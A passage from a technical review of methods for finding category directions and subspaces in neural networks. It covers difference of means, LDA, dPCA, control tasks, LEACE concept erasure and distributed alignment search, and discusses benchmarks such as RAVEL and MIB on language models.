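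Processing after dPCA can also change the angles between axes. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* selected one component for blocks of trials and two for position, then removed the overlaps between them. The final axes are at right angles because of that step, so the angles are not a finding about the neural activity.

### Uses on language models

Difference of means is often used to study language models, including in the representation engineering mentioned earlier. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones in a model's hidden states (its activations at each layer and position in the text). Their probes transferred to new sets of statements about as well as other linear probes did. They also used a version that multiplies the difference by the inverse covariance,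 as LDA does.

TDR and dPCA seem to be much rarer in this field, although nobody appears to have counted. One likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't come in a balanced set of conditions. Another is that many researchers want a direction for only one concept, and in that case LDA and dPCA would give the same direction.

Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) give an example of dPCA in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*. They had 1,100 people tell the story of Cinderella and describe a typical daily routine. An OpenAI model turned each sentence-like piece of these accounts into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers meant to represent its meaning. The researchers used dPCA to separate the changes that both tasks shared over the course of an account from the differences between the tasks.

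They then tested the components on 10,000 stories written by other language models. The shared component distinguished the start of a story from the end with 62.9% accuracy, significantly better than random projections. The task-specific component reached 53.8%, which was not significant. An accuracy of 62.9% is low, but the new stories had nothing to do with Cinderella or daily routines, so this was a demanding test of whether the direction holds across conditions. The result is for embeddings of whole phrases and doesn't show in which layer such a direction first appears.

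Nour and colleagues also built a direction by hand, running from the embeddings of words such as "start" and "beginning" to those of words such as "end" and "finish". A phrase's position along this direction correlated with its place in the Cinderella story (0.25) and in the daily routine (0.43). The method is close to a difference of means, and it required no labels from the stories.

Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, ran a close version of Mante and colleagues' experiment in a language model. Lin turned the motion-and-colour task into text and trained GPT-2 to answer "left" or "right". A two-dimensional plot of the last layer's hidden states, made without labels, mainly showed position in the text and had no obvious relation to context, motion, colour or choice. Classifiers trained with labels could still decode these variables,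 including several from the same unit.

Kobak and colleagues' recordings had a similar imbalance, with 65–90% of the reliable variance in the condition-independent part. The GPT-2 results therefore illustrate why labels are useful. But Lin's main analyses used logistic regression rather than TDR or dPCA, and they don't show whether each variable had a stable direction across contexts, as in the first monkey.

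### Too many units and too few examples

Labels make it easy to find directions that look meaningful but reflect only noise. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units contains only independent noise, and 20 inputs are randomly given one label and 20 another. The two groups' averages will differ slightly in every unit, and the difference of means combines these random differences into a single direction. Along that direction, the groups will be about ten standard deviations apart. A plot of the 40 inputs would show two separate clusters, but the direction would classify new inputs no better than chance.

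LDA has a further problem, because with fewer inputs than units the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a constant μ to each diagonal entry:

w = (Σ + μI)⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

A small μ gives nearly the LDA weights, and a very large one gives nearly the difference of means. In the two-unit layer, accuracy falls from 99.9% with μ = 1 to 74% with μ = 10 and 64% with μ = 100, because too strong a penalty restores the nuisance that LDA was meant to remove.

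Kobak and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in dPCA and set its strength by testing on held-out trials. The penalty had almost no influence in their data, which they attribute to how they estimated the noise. They treated each neuron's noise as independent because they had recorded the neurons at different times. Someone studying an artificial network has every unit's activation for every input, and can't assume that the penalty will matter as little.

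The investigator should also choose the direction, the penalty and the layer without using the held-out data. To check whether the accuracy on those data could be due to chance, the investigator can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. Kobak and colleagues did this 100 times. They counted a component as informative only where its accuracy with the real labels was higher than in all 100 shuffles for at least ten consecutive time points.

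### Control tasks

Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether a probe has memorised its inputs. Because words recur across sentences, a probe for "animal" might learn separately that "cat", "horse" and "otter" are animals, then pass a test on new sentences containing those words. Shuffling gives "cat" different labels in different sentences, so the probe has no consistent word labels to memorise and its accuracy falls to chance.

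Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter comparison. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.) If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control task, most of its success could come from memorisation.

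They tested probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Linear probes were about as accurate on the real tasks as probes with their own hidden layers, but more selective. For parts of speech, probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but much more selective on the second. Accuracy alone could therefore make an early layer look better than it is, because it may simply preserve the identity of each word.

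Bernardi and colleagues' test of all 35 ways of dividing eight digits served a similar purpose. Another safeguard is to hold out words as well as sentences, because a probe that has only memorised "cat" and "horse" has no basis for classifying "otter" as an animal.

### Confounded labels and missing conditions

The labels may also be unevenly distributed. Take the three-unit layer with no interaction, and suppose the data contain 100 red squares and 100 blue circles but only 10 red circles and 10 blue squares. The difference of means between squares and circles is (2, 1.64, 0), although shape affects only unit 1. The 1.64 on unit 2 comes entirely from colour. As in the example of animals and grass, testing on held-out data with the same imbalance would not reveal the mistake.

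Kobak and colleagues correct this by averaging within each condition first, then treating all conditions equally, which brings the difference back to (2, 0, 0). Including colour in the regression also works. If every square is red and every circle is blue, neither method works and the investigator needs new inputs.

dPCA needs data for every combination of the variables, so missing conditions are a particular problem for it. In one dataset, rats judged mixtures of two odours. They made essentially no mistakes on the pure odours, so there was no data for wrong decisions on those odours, and the researchers had to leave them out. They suggest that an additive model fitted to each neuron could fill in the missing averages instead.

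The additive model assumes that the variables don't interact. If the data from the three-unit layer included no blue circles, the model would estimate their activity as blue square + red circle − red square, or (−1, −1, −3k), when the true activity is (−1, −1, k). The estimate is exact if k is zero. Otherwise, the filled-in data would show no interaction, and shape would look more abstract than it is. For an artificial network, creating the missing inputs is usually better than estimating their activity.

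All of this gets harder with more variables because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially. Even in their relatively simple experiments, Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons to separate the parts well.

### Variables that nobody labelled

A method that uses labels can reveal an unlabelled variable that depends on the labelled ones. In another of Kobak and colleagues' tasks, monkeys saw a square and then a second square in either the same or the opposite location. The labels were the first location and the monkey's decision about whether the two locations matched. The unlabelled second location follows from these two labels, and it appeared as a strong interaction between them. Similarly, in the rats, an interaction between odour and decision followed the pattern expected of their confidence in their choice.

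Variables that don't depend on the labels are easier to miss. If an unlabelled variable changes independently of the labelled ones, averaging within conditions discards its effect as noise. An investigator can look for it by subtracting the condition averages and applying PCA or NDM to what is left. If the unlabelled variable changes together with a labelled one, the method will attribute its effect to the labelled variable.

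## Finding subspaces by changing the activations

A direction that distinguishes a category may have no effect on the network's output. In the two-unit layer, subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives the category almost perfectly. But suppose every unit in the next layer uses only the sum of the two. Raising unit 1 and lowering unit 2 by the same amount leaves that sum unchanged, so moving the activations along the direction a probe would find doesn't change the output. Recorded activations can't show which directions the network uses. To find out, an investigator can change the activations and see what happens to the output.

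### Units that help a probe and units that the network needs

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, looked for this gap in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in the other networks. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by their overall activity and by how much more they responded to that class than to others. They trained a linear probe on each group. They also ablated each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

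The probes did best with strongly selective units, including units that responded more to other classes than to the target class. Yet removing the units that responded more to other classes did not make the target class harder for the network to recognise. Most of the damage came from removing units that were both highly selective for the target class and highly active. In one AlexNet layer, removing this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The groups that helped a probe therefore only partly overlapped with the groups whose removal impaired recognition. This pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, removing other groups could also cause a lot of damage.

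The method may partly explain this result. Setting a unit to zero hardly changes it if its activation is usually near zero, so removing active units will tend to do more damage whatever they represent. Ablation can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Because Hayne and colleagues removed whole units, they couldn't test a direction that spans many units.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

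In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the investigator runs the network on a "source" input and records a layer's activity. They then run it on a "base" input, replace part of that layer's activity with the recorded values, and let the network finish. Huang and Hahn used such interventions to check the subspaces that NDM had found.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, p and q, which are each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

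- unit 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- unit 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose an investigator thinks that unit 1 stores p and unit 2 stores q. Let the base input be p = 0, q = 1, and the source input p = 1, q = 1. If so, copying unit 1's activation from the source to the base should change the answer to "true", because p = 1 would come from the source and q = 1 from the base. The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. After the swap they are (0.60, 0.94), which add up to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis is wrong.

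The hypothesis does hold for directions, though. The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating it back gives two coordinates that equal p and q. If the investigator copies the first of these coordinates and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the activations become (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. Copying the rotated coordinate gives the predicted answer for all 16 combinations of base and source, but copying unit 1 gives it for 15, an IIA of 94%. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%. A wrong hypothesis can therefore have a high IIA if few swaps can expose the error. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports a hypothesis on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact match.

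### Distributed alignment search

In the example, we could work out the rotation from the weights. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it in networks where this isn't possible:

1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task and choose one of its intermediate variables.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, work out what the algorithm would answer if the variable had its value from the source and everything else came from the base.
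3. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activation vectors. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's vector with the source's, and then undo the rotation.
5. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the answer from step 2. Adjust the rotation to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
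6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 over many pairs, then measure IIA on new pairs.

When k is 1, the swap changes the activity only along one direction v of length 1:

x_new = x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base)v

DAS therefore needs labels for the output that should follow when the category changes, whereas a probe needs labels for the category's value in each input. The investigator also has to choose k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training DAS separately for several values of k and keeping the best. Boundless DAS, a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation.

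Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a network with three hidden layers. Each input consisted of two pairs of objects, and the task was to classify whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained matching objects or neither did. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, which had 16 units, DAS found eight dimensions for each of the two checks and reached an IIA of 100%. A direct search over groups of whole units reached at most 60%, and chance was about 50%. With the same settings, DAS scored 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third.

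The subspace for the first check apparently stored whether the two objects matched, but not which objects they were. To test whether it stored the objects themselves and left the comparison to later layers, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace to find the identity of the first object. The rotation scored 51%.

The same test had the opposite result in BERT, a language model from 2018. The model had to decide whether one sentence implied another, where the two differed by a single word (for example, "taxi" implies "car"). In layer 9, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implied the other, with an IIA of 100%. But this subspace could be split into two parts that represented the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%, so it represented the words themselves rather than the relation between them.

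These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Geiger and colleagues measured them on the training pairs and reported the best of three runs. They also tried DAS on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at the object task. DAS couldn't raise IIA when these networks were small, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A large enough layer may by chance contain directions that steer the output.

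### Two meanings of "abstraction"

Researchers who use DAS call a match between a network and a simpler algorithm a "causal abstraction". Here, "abstraction" means that the algorithm leaves out most of the network's details. This differs from the sense used for Bernardi and colleagues' recordings, in which a representation is abstract if its coding direction stays the same when other variables change.

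Neither kind of abstraction guarantees the other. BERT matched an algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies another, but the subspace contained word identities, and the score did not require a single direction for the relation. A layer can also have a stable direction for a category without the rest of the network using that direction. The two kinds are closest when k is 1 and the inputs in a pair can come from different conditions. If copying one coordinate of the activations from a daytime photograph to a night-time one changes the network's answer from "other" to "animal", and similar swaps work in general, the coordinate must mean much the same in both kinds of light.

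### Erasing a category

A successful swap shows that changing a subspace is enough to change the output. Erasure tests whether the network needs a category by removing it from the activations and measuring how much performance falls.

Deleting the direction that a probe uses isn't enough. If we remove the difference between the units in the two-unit layer, both units end up at their average, which still predicts the category 57% of the time. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, deals with this by training a probe, deleting its direction and repeating. In the two-unit layer, a second round would also delete the sum, leaving nothing.

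*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", offers a more economical method. Its authors prove that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every category has the same average activation vector. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two categories, its formula reduces to

x_erased = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·a)] a,

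where μ is the overall average activation vector, a is the difference between the category averages, and w = Σ⁻¹a, with Σ the covariance of the activations. LEACE thus reads the category along the same direction as LDA, but removes it along the difference of means. In the two-unit layer, this leaves unit 2 alone and replaces unit 1 with 0.999 times unit 2. The category disappears and the nuisance stays. The mean squared change is about 1.0, whereas setting unit 1 to zero, which would also make the averages equal, would change the activity by 10.0.

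The guarantee applies only to the error measures that linear probes usually minimise. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank members of the two groups better than chance. More importantly, a network's later layers are nonlinear and may recover a category that no linear probe can find.

The LEACE paper erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. This removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360. Erasing parts of speech before layer 8 had little effect on BERT's ability to predict missing words, and erasing them at layer 11 reduced it most. Linear probes, however, identify parts of speech best in earlier layers. Hayne and colleagues found the same kind of gap between probes and ablation. The small effect of erasure in early layers doesn't show that BERT never uses the information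 there, because later layers could probably work out a word's part of speech again from the word and its context.

To prevent such recovery, the researchers also erased parts of speech from every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that had already passed through the earlier erasers. They tested seven language models, two of which are shown here. The numbers are prediction errors in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

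| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace erased | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than erasing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models rely on parts of speech. But Pythia then performed worse than a method that ignores context, which suggests that the erasure also disrupted other things. A random subspace probably contains much less of the activity, so this is a weaker control than Shao and colleagues' comparison with directions of equal total energy. The size of the effect also depends on the erasure method. A similar method that doesn't account for correlations between units raised LLaMA's error to 3.24.

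### A swap can open a dormant pathway

Swaps can have the same main problem as erasure, even though the new values come from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying only some directions can produce activity that no input would. Two dimensions are enough to show this.

Suppose the first coordinate of a layer is +1 for animals and −1 for other things, but has no effect on the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. Suppose the second coordinate is 0 for every input, but raising it to 1 would change the network's answer. They call this direction dormant. The base input is at (−1, 0) and the source is at (1, 0).

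Now we copy the source's position along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71) to the base. The source is at 0.71 along v and the base is at −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the base, giving (0, 1).

| What is copied from the source | Activity after the swap | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
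| Position along the diagonal | (0, 1) | The network changes its answer |

The diagonal varies with the category because of the first coordinate and affects the output because of the second. The network normally uses neither coordinate to tell animals from other things. But any direction that changes the output in the predicted way scores well under DAS, so DAS could select the diagonal.

### The same effect in GPT-2

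Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small as it completed the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Huang and Hahn used. By the ninth layer, the model has stored whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads, the parts that move information between words, then use that order to copy the other name.

The ninth layer also contains an MLP, a block of 3,072 hidden units that seems to contribute little to this task. The model multiplies those units' activations by a matrix to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They tested both on sentences with new names and wording.

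Normally, the correct name's logit is about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's. The table shows how much of this lead each swap removed and how often it made the model choose the wrong name. A loss of more than 100% means that the wrong name's logit was higher on average.

| What is copied | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
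| All of the MLP's hidden activity | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, swapping activations along one direction worked much better than swapping the whole block, and most of the effect depended on disconnected dimensions, which can't influence the output by themselves. Neither was true of the residual stream, where the researchers counted dimensions as disconnected if the three most relevant attention heads couldn't read them. The DAS direction in the residual stream also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affected those heads' attention, so DAS seems to have found information that the model uses.

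Makelov and colleagues expect many MLPs to contain misleading directions. If the residual stream carries a category past an MLP, the category will usually show up in the MLP's activity, including in the disconnected dimensions. Another direction in the MLP will be able to write the category into the residual stream. Adding that direction to a disconnected one that tracks the category gives a diagonal like the one above. This can happen even if the MLP has learned nothing about the category, and the researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, which every update at a given word passes through, and checking the results in other ways.

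### The reply and what remains disputed

Geiger and several of his co-authors disagreed that these directions are illusions, and see them as facts about how the network's representations are arranged. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first criticise the test of removing the disconnected part. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, in which an input x produces the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and the output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Everyone agrees that the signal passes through unit 3. But part of unit 3's axis is also disconnected, because raising unit 3 by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed this part and copied from an input of 5 to an input of 1, the output rose to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejected the direction that carries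 the signal.

The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5. But rescaling also restores the full effect of this network's misleading direction, which combines units 1 and 2. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions, so Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't reliable in general. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the right one.

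Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP direction never succeeded, because it changed only 4.2% of the answers. They consider the correct name's lead over the other name a misleading measure, because a swap that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead without changing anything that matters. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's typical lead of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of it would reduce them to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

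The objection is stronger for Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, where they trained a new direction for each pair of facts. For example, they trained one to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that DAS should learn from many examples and be tested on new ones. A direction fitted to one pair of facts shows only that some swap can make the model give the other answer.

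The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, DAS scored about 70% in the ninth layer's residual stream and 4% in its MLP. The information came mainly from that layer's attention heads. But no head scored above 0% alone, and the two most important scored less than 20% together. Name order was spread across the heads, much as a category can be spread across units.

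The disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. In the two-dimensional example, we could say that the network has a disconnected direction and a dormant one, or that two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both carry the category and their effects always cancel. Both descriptions give the same output for every normal input. Makelov and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely, especially if it would have to happen in every MLP that the signal passes. Wu and colleagues accept that a network can have several valid descriptions. The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues, at least for anyone who wants to know what a network has learned, because if a direction works just as well after the weights are replaced, we can infer little from it about what the network learned in training.

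### Maps that are too flexible

DAS uses rotations, so it can find only variables that occupy a linear subspace. A more flexible map could also find variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for its task.

Their theorem requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts and digital images are. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the exact input, and for each possible output, each layer must have some activity that produces it. The network must also solve the task and have enough units to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, an invertible map exists that makes every swap give the predicted output. Roughly speaking, the activity identifies the input, so the map itself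 can run the algorithm and then select activity that leads to the right answer.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such a map could be learned from data. They repeated the experiment with two pairs of objects, using an invertible neural network in place of the rotation. With rotations, IIA fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the nonlinear map, it was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. For one hypothesis, that the network stores the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

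The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences with two names. With nonlinear maps, untrained models of every size scored 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the maps could still match them to an algorithm that solves it. All these scores come from held-out examples, so testing on new sentences of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

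Probes have a similar problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. Control tasks were one response, but Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. A practical precaution is to run DAS on the same network with random weights. If the score is just as high, the map or the size of the layer probably explains it.

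Rotations are much safer than unrestricted maps because they can't compute a nonlinear function of the activity. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while IIA with an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. But using rotations doesn't rule out accidental successes, as the experiments with very wide random networks and random MLP weights show. It also makes failures ambiguous, because a low score in the third layer could mean that the variable is no longer there or that the network now encodes it nonlinearly.

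Another reason to use a linear map when looking for an abstract representation is that a nonlinear map might recover the category perfectly even from a layer that has no stable direction for it.

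## How the methods compare

The methods start from different information and produce different kinds of output, so no single score can rank them. The table lists the main differences.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Does it test use by the network? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | Labels for the category | A ranking of units | No | Missing a category spread over many units |
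| PCA | Activations | Directions at right angles, in order of variance | No | Discarding a category with little variance |
| NDM | Activations | Subspaces that together cover the layer | No | Leaving a small category inside a much larger subspace |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Activations, usually a great many | Thousands of directions, with few active at once | No | Splitting one variable among many features |
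| Difference of means, LDA | Labels for one category | One direction | No | Keeping a shared nuisance (difference of means) or fitting noise (LDA) |
| TDR, dPCA | Labels for several variables, ideally in every combination | One axis per variable (TDR) or several components per variable (dPCA) | No | Depending on the order of the variables (TDR) or hiding an interaction (dPCA) |
| DAS | A proposed algorithm for the task, and pairs of inputs | A subspace that changes the output as the algorithm predicts | Yes | Using a pathway that is normally dormant |

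Only DAS changes the activations while it searches. The other methods work from recorded activations, but an investigator can test their results afterwards, for example by swapping the activity along a principal component or in a chosen group of units.

The table doesn't show that the label-free methods usually still need labels to choose the directions that match a particular category. PCA on a layer of 4,096 units, for example, returns up to 4,096 components to choose from. A poor score can therefore come from poor directions or from a poor choice among them.

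### Changing a city's continent but not its language

Two benchmarks test the methods by swapping the part of a layer's activity that each method identifies. The older one, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For example, a language model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". Swapping in the part of Tokyo's activity that supposedly represents the continent should change the answer to "Asia". After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

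The score averages how often the target attribute changes as it should and how often the other attributes stay the same. The researchers generally kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so a swap that changed nothing would score at least 50%.

"Finding task-relevant abstractions in neural network layers with population subspaces" tests the methods on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model. The raw-unit method learns a mask that gives each unit a number between 0 and 1. This number sets how far the unit's activation moves from the base's value to the source's. Training adjusts these numbers until the output changes as intended, while a penalty limits how many units the mask changes. The PCA and sparse autoencoder methods instead train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and keep the components or features with large enough weights.

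On entities left out of training, DAS scored 56.5%, raw units 52.2%, the autoencoder 48.6% and PCA 39.5%. PCA and the autoencoder did worse than a swap that changed nothing. The autoencoder was at an extra disadvantage because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its swaps introduce errors unrelated to the attribute.

DAS often changed attributes other than the target. Its subspace for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time, because its training rewarded only changes to the target attribute. When Huang and colleagues added training examples in which the answer should stay the same, the score rose to 60.1%. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, remained hard to separate with all five supervised methods, so the model itself may not represent them separately.

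The comparison between raw units and PCA wasn't equal because the researchers chose units by their effect on the output and principal components by how well they predicted the attribute.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, removed this imbalance by using the same kind of mask, trained on swaps, to select units, principal components and autoencoder features. The name stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One half of it compares methods for finding the parts of a model that a task depends on, and the other half compares methods for finding variables, in five tasks:

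- the continent, country and language of cities, taken from RAVEL
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt states the answer and the variables are the position and the letter of the correct choice
- school science questions in the same format, with the same two variables
- two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one
- the sentences about Mary and John, where the variables are the repeated name and its position

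The models were Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model was tested on every task. The table below gives RAVEL's original scores for unseen entities, followed by results from the newer benchmark. The newer scores are averaged over all layers. They are also averaged over Gemma and Llama, except the score for the carried one, which is for Llama only.

| What the swap uses | RAVEL, Llama2-7B | City attributes | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carried one |
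|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 56.5% | 65.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 54% |
| Raw units | 52.2% | 58.7% | 64.5% | 66.0% | 47% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 53.8% | 52.5% | 68.0% | 37% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 38% |
| The whole vector | 40.5% | 48.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 35% |

Whether learned features beat raw units depends on how the method learned them. Across all models and variables scored by accuracy, DAS had a higher average over layers than raw units in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was the carry-the-one variable in Gemma, where Mueller and colleagues consider the results no better than chance. PCA beat raw units in only two of the 18, both for answer position in the science questions. Autoencoder features did worse than raw units in all 16 of their comparisons. In GPT-2, which was scored by error instead of accuracy, DAS had the lowest error on both variables.

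The ranking is less clear when each method uses its best layer. Raw units match or beat DAS in both Gemma and Llama at finding the letter of the correct answer, but so does replacing the whole vector, which scores 100%. This probably works because, late in the network, the activity at the last token contains little that matters except the answer. Results from such a layer therefore don't show which method is better at isolating a variable.

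The mask over raw units can include a large group of units, so it is a population method that keeps the original axes. Its good results therefore don't mean that single units represent these variables. DAS's advantage suggests that directions combining units are usually better.

Neither benchmark tested NDM, TDR or dPCA. In GPT-2, NDM scored 0.71 and raw units scored 0.21 in tests by NDM's own developers, which measured how concentrated a variable was in one subspace.

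### Later results on the same tasks

At least one label-free method has since done better than raw units. *From Directions to Regions* uses the same kind of mask to choose among the centres and directions of its local regions. This method beat raw units in five of six comparisons on city attributes. For continents, it also scored slightly higher than DAS, with 85.7% against 84.2% in Gemma and 81.6% against 81.1% in Llama. On the colour questions, it did slightly worse than raw units in both models. These comparisons aren't exact, because the researchers scored their method on validation data and copied the other scores from Mueller and colleagues.

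The researchers also repeated the test in Gemma with only the centres of the regions. Scores for city attributes stayed about the same, but the score for the colour questions fell from 80% to 39%. The region a city's activity is in seems almost enough to identify its continent, whereas the position of an answer depends on variation within regions. A high score for regions is therefore not evidence of a shared direction.

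Methods that extend DAS have also raised some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the newer benchmark. One team submitted two versions of DAS with nonlinear steps. In Llama, the simpler version raised the layer average for city attributes from 65.3% to 75.3%, but it scored 53% on the carried 1 in addition, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

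Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods may find variables the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues showed with untrained models. They call for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model.

### How holding the token fixed rescued PCA

Variance may still be useful for finding a category, despite PCA's failures in these benchmarks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) compared several ways of estimating the same directions in a small six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network read sequences made up of six different symbols. Each sequence followed one of several tasks, each defined by a set of probabilities for which symbol comes next. To predict well, the network had to infer the current task from the sequence.

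In the middle layers, the activity was approximately

overall average + task vector + token vector,

where the task vector depends only on the task, and the token vector depends only on the current symbol. With task labels, an investigator can estimate a task vector by averaging the activity for that task and subtracting the overall average. Yan and colleagues compared these class means with two label-free methods, both of which used PCA and then grouped the results into clusters. One pooled all the activations, while the other first conditioned on the current token.

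The test of the fourth-layer vectors replaced the task part of the activity with a chosen mixture of task vectors, then measured how far the network's predictions were from the ideal predictions for that mixture. Before the change, this error was about 0.23 for every method. The last column shows how often the activity in a second model, trained on a different range of tasks, indicated the same most likely task as an exact calculation from the sequence.

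| Estimator | Task labels? | Variance explained | Error after the change | Same task, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | Yes | 0.90 | 0.062 | 100% |
| PCA after conditioning on the token | No | 0.90 | 0.063 | 99% |
| Pooled PCA | No | 0.81 | 0.093 | 51% |
| Random vectors of the same length | No | 0.58 | 0.223 | Not reported |

In the first model, pooled PCA was worse than the other methods but still identified the right task every time. In the second, it failed on about half the positions, while PCA after conditioning on the token remained almost perfect.

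Conditioning on the current token helped because the token accounted for about as much variance as the task, so the leading components of the pooled activations mixed the two. The token vector is constant among activations with the same current token, so subtracting their average removes it. Most of the remaining variance is due to the task, which PCA can then find.

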